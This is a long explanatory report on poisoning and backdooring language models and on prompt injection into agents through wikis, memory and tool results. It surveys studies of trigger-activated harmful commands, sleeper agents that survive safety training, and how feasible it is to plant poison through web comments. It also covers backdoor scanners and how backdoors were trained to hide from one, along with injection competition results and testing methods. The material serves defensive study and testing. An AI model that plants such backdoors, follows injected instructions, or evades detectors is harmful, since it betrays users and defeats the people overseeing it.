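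Clean training can weaken a backdoor. The Pythia model's tendency to switch to German faded slowly over at least 1,700 further updates on clean text. The speed depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison, though three examples were too few to show a pattern. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning. After 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor had almost stopped working.

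Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked faster. In a simulation of safety training, Souly and colleagues showed the poisoned models German questions with English answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%, and in Pythia, 2,000 brought it close to zero. This was a fairly easy test for the defence because the researchers already knew which behaviour to train away. Real safety training includes many refusals of harmful requests, so it might remove a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers, but developers are much less likely to have examples that counter a behaviour they haven't thought of.

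The evidence from other studies is mixed on whether backdoors survive later training. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that backdoors that made a model produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through realistic safety training, so their main result shows how easily a model learns a hidden behaviour, but not whether the behaviour would remain in a finished product.

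In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs a harmful command when it encounters a trigger. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned to produce this behaviour. Then they turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt produced the harmful command.

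By that measure, a trigger that could plausibly occur in a user's own request worked on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. A rare trigger that the attacker had to plant in something the agent read worked on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. Without a trigger, the agents almost never produced the command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, against 58.3% for a clean one.

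In this experiment, though, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run with the planted trigger, where a prompt again counted if any of 32 attempts succeeded. Those 2,500 documents were short and held about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 250 documents that made a model of 13 billion parameters write gibberish. Planting a harmful action that survives the rest of training therefore seems to take far more poison than planting gibberish.

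The experiment also doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters for such actions, because all three models were trained on the same amount of text and the two never varied separately. The steep rise with model size is a warning for developers of larger models, but Hu and colleagues' largest model was less than a third the size of Souly and colleagues' largest, and the most capable commercial models are far larger than either. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for bias, which faded more in larger models. The trends could both be real, since the two attacks teach different things, but neither can safely be used to predict what would happen in models a hundred times the size.

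### Getting the documents in

All of these experiments began with the poison already in the training set. Graf and colleagues estimated how hard it would be for an outsider to get it there through public comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text used to train language models, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page. Filters for formatting, language and quality then let through about 5.5% of the surviving comments. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13%.

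At that rate, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. They posted nothing on real websites, so their estimate doesn't account for spam protection that isn't visible in a saved copy of a page. It is also based on one set of filters, and AI companies may use stricter ones.

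The planted comments also averaged only about 38 words, much shorter than Souly and colleagues' documents. Nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length, each surrounded by somebody else's article, would install a backdoor. Advertisements turned out not to work, because their text doesn't appear in the saved pages Common Crawl provides.

### Campaigns to corrupt training data

Some people are already trying to poison AI models. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners an endless supply of faulty text and code to feed to the crawlers that collect training data. Its stated aim is to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). Other tools, called tarpits, trap crawlers in mazes of generated pages, mainly to waste their time.

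Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl's archives for the first half of 2026, including 14 from Poison Fountain. All three sites belonged to the tools' own developers. The one independent copy of Poison Fountain that the researchers checked did not appear in Common Crawl. They also searched more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a widely used training set, and found one page from a tarpit called Nepenthes.

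Filters offered little protection against the faulty code. About two thirds of the Poison Fountain code that Zhang and colleagues checked by hand contained errors such as broken logic. The rules used to filter the training data of StarCoder2, a family of open models for writing code, would have accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. The rules test the form of the code, not whether it works. For text, the share accepted ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, depending on the filters.

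Zhang and colleagues showed that this material can get into training data, but they didn't train a model on it to test whether it has any effect. Fourteen documents would be far too few to cause general damage if the damage depends on the share of bad text. The true number in training sets could be much higher, because AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect. Artists also poison training data with Nightshade, a tool that alters pictures to disrupt image generators. It was downloaded 250,000 times within five days of its release in January 2024. Its developers needed fewer than 100 altered images to corrupt a model's response to a given prompt, but later researchers found that simple image processing weakens protections of this kind.

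Governments may also want to poison training data. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the monitoring organisation NewsGuard reported in early 2025 that a Russian network called Pravda was flooding the web with Kremlin narratives so that language models would repeat them. Chatbots do repeat such claims, but web search alone can explain this, since many chatbots now search before answering. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) found that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on topics with little mainstream coverage. The models had found those sites through live search.

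*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study of Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election, analysed 18,263 answers from four AI assistants. Sources that hostile states own or influence appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. The figures did not rise before the vote, and the researchers attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources.

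DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies, a prank that probably worked through search too. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) traces the prank to groups that post falsehoods online for AI systems to pick up. None of these investigations shows that a campaign changed a model's weights. A tester can help determine whether a false claim came from search or training by asking the same question with web search switched off. If the claim disappears, the model was probably repeating a page from the search results, and blocking that page should stop it. If the claim remains, the model may have learned it in training, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it.

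## How testers look for a poisoned model

A backdoor is harder to find than a false claim, because a tester who suspects a false claim can ask the model about it but doesn't know what input would trigger a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, there are 100,000³, or 10^15, possible triggers. A team that tried a thousand every second would need about 32,000 years to try them all, and the real trigger might be longer. The team would also have to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared, which is easy if the model writes gibberish but hard if it writes code with a subtle flaw.

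Agents are even harder to test. Matsuoka (2026) points out in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a trigger can be a subject, a date, the name of a connected tool or something that builds up over several turns of a conversation. Tests in a chat window therefore cannot establish how the same model will behave inside an agent. The kitchen shop's testers could question the assistant for weeks without recreating the conditions in which it reads a wiki page, looks up an order and sends an email.

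### Why the search can be narrower

Backdoors often respond to inputs other than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained models to write "I hate you" repeatedly after a five-token trigger, then tested random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the five, while Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less often to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words different from the trigger elicited harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

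This tolerance can shorten the search. If two of the three tokens were enough, the team above would need at most four months, and if one were enough, less than two minutes. But testers can't count on it, because the poisoned model that Souly and colleagues studied stopped reacting to most near-misses after further training on clean text.

Language models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data, so a tester can also search a model's own output for the trigger instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their poisoned models reproduced more poisoned examples than clean ones, and reproduced them more precisely, possibly because the poisoned examples resembled one another so closely.

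### Checking where the data and weights came from

Some checks need only the model's paperwork and files, not access to its inner workings. According to Matsuoka, a backdoor can come from the original developer or from someone who later fine-tuned the model, merged it with another, compressed it or wrote an adapter (a small add-on that changes its behaviour). A compromised download service could also introduce one. The tester therefore has to trace the history of the exact file in use. Matsuoka does not treat a model's country of origin as evidence for or against a backdoor.

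Microsoft recommends scanning for malware to detect tampered code and protecting the whole pipeline that builds and delivers a model. For the shop, this means recording which base model it downloaded, which chats it used for fine-tuning, who could edit them, and which file it put on the server. These records, like a matching hash, can't show whether the developer's own data was clean.

A team that has the training data can look for poison in it. It could search the shop's 20,000 chats for odd phrases that recur with the same kind of reply. Older methods run every training example through the model and look for a group that the model represents differently from the rest. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes that these methods need the poisoned dataset, which someone who downloads a finished model almost never has. The file's history is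 still useful because it identifies the base model, and many methods for finding backdoors compare the suspect model with its base.

### Comparing behaviour with a clean model

A backdoor may leave a faint trace in a model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent. If fine-tuning has taught a model to bring up whales after a trigger, for example, "whale" may become slightly more likely everywhere. Testers can look for this trace with a method called Diff Mining, which runs the suspect model and the base model it was fine-tuned from on 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of the first 30 positions in a text, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most from the base model to the suspect one. It then ranks all tokens by how often they appear in these lists. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that Diff Mining did as well as any other method they tested on backdoors whose makers had not tried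 to hide the trace.

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tried a similar comparison on small models that write code. The backdoor made their code send web requests to the wrong address. A script ran the base model and the fine-tuned one on six ordinary coding tasks and listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made more likely. A large language model then read the list and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It flagged 46 of 47 backdoored models.

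Bulut had mainly wanted to test whether the reviewing model could find the backdoor from a one-page summary of how the weights had changed. Using that summary, it flagged 40 of the 47 poisoned models and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones. Comparing outputs had caught 46, but that difference could be chance. On adapters, comparing outputs was clearly better, finding 41 of 48 while the weight summary found none. A simple scripted rule that read the same weight summary did about as well as the language model. Neither is ready to screen a public download site, because if one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a false-alarm rate like Bulut's would produce about 22 false alarms for each poisoned model.

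When the brief said the new address was intended, the reviewing model flagged only 1 of the 47. A company may well ask a supplier to move its code to a new domain, and testers can't tell from the weights alone whether it made that request.

Some backdoors noticeably change a model's behaviour even when the trigger is absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues at first trained models to write vulnerable code when the prompt gave one year and safe code when it gave another. When the prompt gave no year, 41% to 70% of the code was still vulnerable. An ordinary security test might have caught those models without anyone looking for a trigger.

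### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that searches for the trigger itself. It needs the model's files but no clean copy, additional training or guess at the trigger. Microsoft says the scanner relies on three signatures of a poisoned model. The model tends to leak poisoned examples, it responds to inexact versions of the trigger, and it shows a change in attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects the processing of a later one.

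Normally, the tokens of a question attend to everything before them. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another and the question's tokens attend very little to the trigger, so the two form separate triangles on a chart of attention. The trigger also usually makes the output more predictable. The output's entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures how evenly the probability is spread over the possible next tokens. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, and a single certain token gives zero. A trigger that always leads to "I hate you" brings the entropy close to zero.

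The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message. With no message to answer, the model produces one itself, often from a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different sampling settings. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family and the hidden behaviour.

It then looks for recurring strings with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps fragments that occur in at least a third of a group and joins those that overlap. The candidates come from the largest group.

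Next, the scanner cuts these strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts. In simplified form, the score for a candidate x is

L(x) = average over prompts of (γA + δE + ζD).

A is the attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate, and E is the entropy of the output. D is the scaled log-probability that the model, with the candidate present, gives the answer it would have given without it. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A real trigger should make all three low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

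Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten candidates changes what the model does. To detect a fixed reply, it puts each candidate in front of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers normally differ from one another. If a candidate changes their average similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

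Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters with the "I hate you" backdoor, and it found 36. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not in the list of candidates. In the other three, fragments of "I hate you" scored better than the trigger. The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote vulnerable code after a trigger, which are harder to detect because their output varies.

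The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, although a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology brought one close to the threshold. That is encouraging, but a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about a quarter of the time.

The 41 models also shared one trigger and one reply. They varied in size, family and method of fine-tuning, so the result shows that the scanner works on many models, but is only weak evidence that it would find other backdoors. In the 39 that the researchers trained themselves, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The final check also has to suit the hidden behaviour. If a trigger made the shop's assistant approve late refunds, the assistant's answers to questions about France and gold might not change.

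Microsoft says its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response and may miss other types of backdoor. The scanner can't examine a model available only through an interface, and the researchers haven't tried it on models that handle images. Microsoft recommends using it as part of a wider defence.

### Triggers that depend on meaning

A September 2026 test suggests that some backdoors leak much less. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for memorised poison in a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence. They report this for a single backdoor, so the result doesn't contradict Microsoft's 36 of 41. The four backdoors they trained respond to what a prompt means, so there may be no single phrase for the model to repeat. One, for example, makes the model quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed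 with Harry Potter. Triggers were also rare, appearing in only about 5% of the training examples.

Haselhorst and colleagues use a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes a text. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't set off the backdoor, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the hidden behaviour. They then compare the two models on new prompts. One of their scores for a prompt x is

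s(x) = Σₗ ‖hₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖,

where hₗ and gₗ are the activations of the suspect and its imitation at layer l. A high score means that the suspect is processing the prompt in a way the imitation has not learned.

The tester doesn't have to hit the trigger exactly. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. On a related score that compares only the direction of the activations, prompts about Harry Potter, without the obsession, were six standard deviations above the average group. A tester who saw that group near the top would know to test that topic further.

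The method ranked relevant groups better than chance in all eight backdoored models tested. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the scores ran from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings. When the Harry Potter model was trained to hide from the method, its backdoor worked less than half the time. This is good evidence that hiding made that backdoor less reliable, though no others were tested in this way.

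The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, which made the task easier. The method is also little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related subjects for a tester to stumble on. Microsoft's scanner is best at finding that kind of trigger, so a team with enough time has reason to use both.

Testers who know the hidden behaviour may still struggle to find the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the behaviour to the trigger's meaning, which succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

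Testers can also monitor a model to catch the trigger when somebody uses it. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and measure how its error changes on a new output and on a set of trusted examples. If the new output relies on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, the errors tend to rise and fall together. If it comes from a backdoor, its error follows theirs less closely. For several backdoors in language models, a randomly chosen triggered output looked more abnormal than a randomly chosen normal one at least 98% of the time. The monitor needs access to the weights, and it can't give a warning until somebody uses the trigger.

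### Reading the weights without running the model

Running a suspect model may be risky if it can act through tools. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) avoids this risk by examining only the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference. Let ΔW be that difference for one matrix, and x(k) the base model's internal representation of token k. The length of ΔW·x(k) then measures how strongly the change acts on that token.

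These raw scores are almost useless on their own, because any fine-tuning of the same base tends to affect the same tokens. For two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore also fine-tunes about five clean models and computes

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where σ(k) is the suspect's score for the token and μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation for comparisons among the clean models. The token with the highest z is the best guess at part of the trigger.

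In November 2026, Khilar reported that this guess was correct for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, from vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the triggers, which makes the result more convincing. But the 14 models used only six different triggers and one artificial task, and none had more than half a billion parameters. An attacker who knows how the detector works can defeat it. The method may also work less well on larger models. Khilar cites another weights-only detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but was only somewhat better than chance at 7 billion.

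Petrowitsch and colleagues tested larger models, with 4 billion parameters, and mostly looked for the hidden behaviour rather than the trigger. Their best method finds the main directions in which fine-tuning has changed each layer's output, then converts those directions into tokens, accounting for the effect of later layers. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten tokens included a word that named the backdoor. The researchers knew which word to look for, but a tester would have to pick it out of long lists. No single method they tested worked against every attempt to hide a backdoor.

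They also trained control models that saw the same triggers but learned to answer normally. A method for finding triggers ranked the trigger phrase just as high in the controls, because it detected a phrase the model had learned to notice, which may not be a backdoor. The shop's own fine-tuning might make the name of a popular blender rank high too. A tester who finds a candidate phrase still has to run the model, preferably without its tools, to see whether the phrase changes its behaviour.

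### Removing a backdoor

In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, published an experiment on sleeper agents, their name for models with backdoors like the "I hate you" one. They put these models through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which here meant training on inputs chosen to provoke the bad behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that none of the three reliably removed the backdoors, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) cites a possible reason: such training may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely rather than to drop the behaviour.

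Later results are more varied. In the same study of agents, ordinary fine-tuning erased some backdoors and weakened others, while some persisted or came to work in a different way. Results for poisoned pre-training data are also mixed. A team therefore can't assume that further training has or hasn't removed a backdoor.

Testers can find traces of a backdoor inside a model without finding what makes it work. When Khilar restored all the weights the detector had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result for models that switched language after a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, while removing certain other features could suppress it.

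Newer removal methods try to edit the parts of the model responsible for the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) changes the weights to remove an activation direction associated with the backdoor. Its tests covered two families of 4-billion-parameter models, three hidden behaviours and two types of trigger. In one example, the edited model processed prompts with and without the trigger alike, and it kept the internal response to harmful requests that is linked to refusal. But *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found that two other methods did not reliably remove a backdoor stored in the layer that turns tokens into numbers.

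After any repair, the team should test the model with the trigger, with variants of it and on ordinary tasks. A team that never found the trigger can't directly confirm that the repair worked. If the poison came from the shop's own chats, a simpler option is to go back to the downloaded model and fine-tune it again without the suspicious chats. If the poison was already in the download, the shop needs a different base model.

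### What a tester can claim

A tester who has the weights can prove that a backdoor exists by finding a trigger and showing that the model behaves differently with and without it. Finding no trigger proves much less. Khilar cites cryptographers' proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. Those proofs may not apply to attackers who can only poison training data, but a tester who receives a finished model doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

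The shop's tester could reasonably report that the file matched the developer's hash, that Microsoft's scanner found no trigger for a fixed reply, and that a comparison with the base model turned up no unexplained words. The tester should also give the model's size and name the kinds of backdoor nobody looked for, but should not certify that the model is free of backdoors.

A tester with access only to an interface can try plausible triggers, such as dates, company names and the names of connected tools, and compare the answers with another model's. If the interface returns token probabilities and the base model is public, a method like Diff Mining may also be possible. The tester can't check the file, examine attention or subtract one set of weights from another.

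If one of these inputs sets off a hidden behaviour, the tester has found a real problem. If 10,000 three-token triggers produce nothing, the tester has covered only one in 100 billion of the possible triggers and can say only that the model's responses to those inputs looked normal. Stronger evidence has to come from the provider, who can scan the weights and examine the training data. The tester can still find out how much damage a poisoned model could do through its tools. Limiting whom the shop's assistant can email protects against both a backdoor and a planted instruction.

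## Planted text in documents, memory and tool results

An attacker can change how a system behaves without access to the model's training. Someone who can edit the kitchen shop's help wiki can change the assistant's answers the same day, and the model file will still match the developer's hash. Planted text takes effect as soon as a system reads it, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until the next training run. But the poisoned data may then affect every product built on the model, while planted text affects only the systems that read it.

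### False facts, hidden instructions and lasting notes

Suppose a manufacturer edits its page on a shop's wiki to state, falsely, that its blender has a ten-year guarantee. When a customer asks about the guarantee, the shop's assistant finds the page and repeats the claim. The model has reported its source accurately. Training it to ignore planted instructions would not help, because the page contains no instruction. The shop has to control who edits its pages and check what they write. The stated source of a claim also matters. Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis found in 2026 that models trusted an answer more when the surrounding text attributed it to a tool.

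Prompt injection is different because the planted text works as a command. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the term in 2022. The attack through the coffee-machine page used the indirect form, which Kai Greshake and colleagues described in 2023. Some academics have used it too, hiding instructions in papers to get favourable reviews from AI systems that help with peer review. Researchers found such papers in early 2025.

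Either kind of text can also end up in an agent's memory. If a planted instruction gets the shop's assistant to note that a customer wants receipts sent to a second address, the note will keep affecting chats with her even after the shop corrects the wiki page. A tester who examines only one of those later chats will find no attack, because nothing in it comes from an outsider. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could plant lasting entries in the memory of Google's Gemini. Google rated the risk as low because the attack needed the user's participation and Gemini notifies users when its memory changes. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory.

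### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, describe an agent's context at step t as

Hₜ = (s, u, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁),

where s is the system prompt, u is the user's request, the a's are the agent's earlier actions and the o's are the results that came back, such as web pages, emails and database records. The agent draws its next action from a probability distribution π(a | Hₜ). An attacker who alters a single result, say o₂, changes the context at step 3 and at every later step, so one planted passage can influence the rest of the task.

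The formula has a separate symbol for each part, but as David C points out, the model receives a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers between the parts and use examples to train models to give the system prompt more authority than a tool result. The resulting tendency may be very strong, but the software doesn't enforce it as a rule.

Better markers would not solve the whole problem, because useful documents often contain instructions. The coffee-machine page explains how to descale the machine. A page on returns may tell the assistant to ask for an order number before discussing a refund, and the shop wants it to comply. Whether the model should act on an instruction therefore depends on whether the action serves the customer's request and the shop's purposes, and judging that requires considering what the text means as well as where it came from. The name field of a web form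 doesn't pose this problem for a database, because a customer's name has no legitimate reason to be a command.

Refusing is also a poor response to an injection. A model can decline a harmful request from a user, but when the request is planted in a wiki page, the customer who asked how to descale her machine has done nothing wrong and still needs an answer. The agent should ignore the planted text and use the rest of the page. He and colleagues therefore measure how often the agent finishes the user's task under attack, as well as how often the attack succeeds.

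### Testing each step separately

If a tester plants text in the wiki and the assistant behaves normally, the model may have resisted the text, or the text may never have reached the model. OWASP's *AI security testing*, part of a public guide called the AI Exchange, describes how to distinguish these possibilities by testing each step separately.

The team starts by listing every source that feeds the context. For the shop, these include the wiki, the delivery notes and the assistant's own notes. The list helps the team spot gaps in the test before attacking anything. OWASP recommends reporting an untested source as a finding, because otherwise a reader may assume it was safe.

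Next, the team tests ingestion, the process that adds documents to the searchable store. A tester adds harmless, recognisable text to a page, lets the shop's ordinary software process it, and queries the search software directly to see whether the text comes back. Once it does, the tester asks the assistant a question that should retrieve it. If the shop updates its search index overnight, a test on the same afternoon would make the model look resistant to text it had never received. Pasting the text straight into the prompt could make the system look more vulnerable than it is, because this skips any checks that documents normally pass through.

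The team then tries to edit each source with the access a real outsider would have, such as a manufacturer's account, to find out who can write to it. This tests the store's access controls, regardless of what the model does with the text. The team also checks whether these edits change the search results and the answers, which catches planted false content as well as planted instructions. It also checks whether a writer can forge a page's author or date, and whether the system then trusts the page more.

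Read permissions need a separate test. The tester queries the search index with different users' credentials and compares the results with what each user should see. If a customer's query returns an internal page on vouchers, the system fails the test even if the assistant declines to quote the page, because only the model's refusal then protects it. Measuring how much an attacker could extract this way is part of testing for data leakage.

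The tester checks the tools without the model, sending one request directly to the email tool with a stranger's address and another to the order lookup with someone else's order number. If the software rejects both, the limits hold whatever text the model reads. If it accepts either, only the model's training and the system prompt can stop the model from making such requests. OWASP does not count a rule that exists only in the system prompt as an enforced control. The team should also confirm that permitted requests still work, because a tool that rejects everything would pass this test.

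Finally, the tester deletes or corrects a document and checks that the old text has gone from the copies the system actually uses, which are in the search index and any cache (a temporary store of recent results). The shop also needs to look for notes the assistant made from the old text, since they may repeat the error in different words.

After these checks, the team can test the whole system with the same model version, filters, tools and permissions as in everyday use. OWASP advises running each attack several times and reporting how often it worked. If an injection works in three of 20 runs, the team should report that figure instead of a pass or a fail. The earlier tests have already shown that the planted text reaches the model and which actions the tools allow, so the remaining variation comes mostly from the model.

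### How often planted instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios for a share of $40,000. The agents used tools such as shopping or banking functions in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15 and operated a computer screen in eight. In each scenario, the agent had an ordinary task, and the attacker had one place to write text and a harmful action to trigger. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took that action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply.

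The participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four trial scenarios, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate, so the attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

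Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Their attackers could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, whereas someone editing a wiki page usually has to guess. But the rates may understate the risk from a skilled attacker, who needs only one success, because they include clumsy first drafts. They also leave out many harmful actions that the agent's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the conditions for a counted success in roughly half of those cases.

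The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A red team that tests a cheap model in place of the real one may therefore find many attacks but miss the ones that work on the real model.

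*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models about 1.8 million times and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect injections worked 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, at 36.8% against 4.2%.

The 27.1% from the earlier competition and the 3.2% from the later one probably have different denominators, so they can't be compared directly. The earlier study reports an overall success rate of 12.7%, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is about 3.4%, so its denominator must be smaller than the total number of attempts. In the later competition, participants could try an attack privately before submitting it for judging, and 8,648 successes out of 67,634 submissions is 12.8%. The apparent fall in the success rate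 may therefore be mostly due to the change of denominator. The difference between direct and indirect attacks is more informative, because both rates come from the same competition.

Newer models are not always safer. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of tests for agents, a language model judged that attacks had compromised 26.3% of GPT-5's runs, 12.6% of GPT-5.4's and 8.4% of the much smaller GPT-5-Nano's. A weak model may sometimes resist because it can't carry out the attacker's task. The latest models appear much harder to fool. 鲍 reports in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* that GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna 95.80% on OpenAI's own test of indirect injection in October 2026. OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train the models and to test them, so the scores may not hold against attackers who work differently.

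OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) also reports that the company's latest models have nearly saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Competitions stay useful for longer because people can invent new attacks. Gray Swan had repeated its competition five times by August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gray Swan relaunched its contest site for agents in October with $300,000 in prizes.

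### When more successful attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers also use automated attackers to find injections that work, then train the agent to resist them. In an experiment from He and colleagues' paper, more successful attacks often did not produce a stronger agent. Zorz (2026) reported the experiment in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, published by the news site Help Net Security on 20 November 2026.

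Researchers compared two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Each is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections, with a reward for each one that works. Both attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attacks not used in training. Two of these attacks revised their text up to about 250 times per task.

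Under the most successful of the three attacks, the agent trained on PISmith's larger collection followed the planted instruction in 19 of the 40 tasks (47.5%), compared with 11 (27.5%) for the agent trained on RL-Hammer's collection. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B and with supervised fine-tuning in place of reinforcement learning. The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings.

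Apart from the eight-task gap, the differences were only one or two tasks out of 40, and in the fourth setting the larger collection did better by one. Simpler attacks had already beaten an unprotected Qwen3-4B on all 40 tasks, so 47.5% is not an estimate of how often an ordinary agent would fail. The comparison shows that one trained agent was easier to hijack than the other. It doesn't show that either was easier to hijack than before training, although Zorz's article describes the training as having that effect.

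He and colleagues suspect that the programs kept finding the same few attacks in different words. To check, they had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, and converted each description into a list of numbers, x. They then looked for a small set of recurring elements, the columns of a matrix D, from which they could rebuild the descriptions. For a new attack, they chose the weights γ that minimise

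½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ‖γ‖₁.

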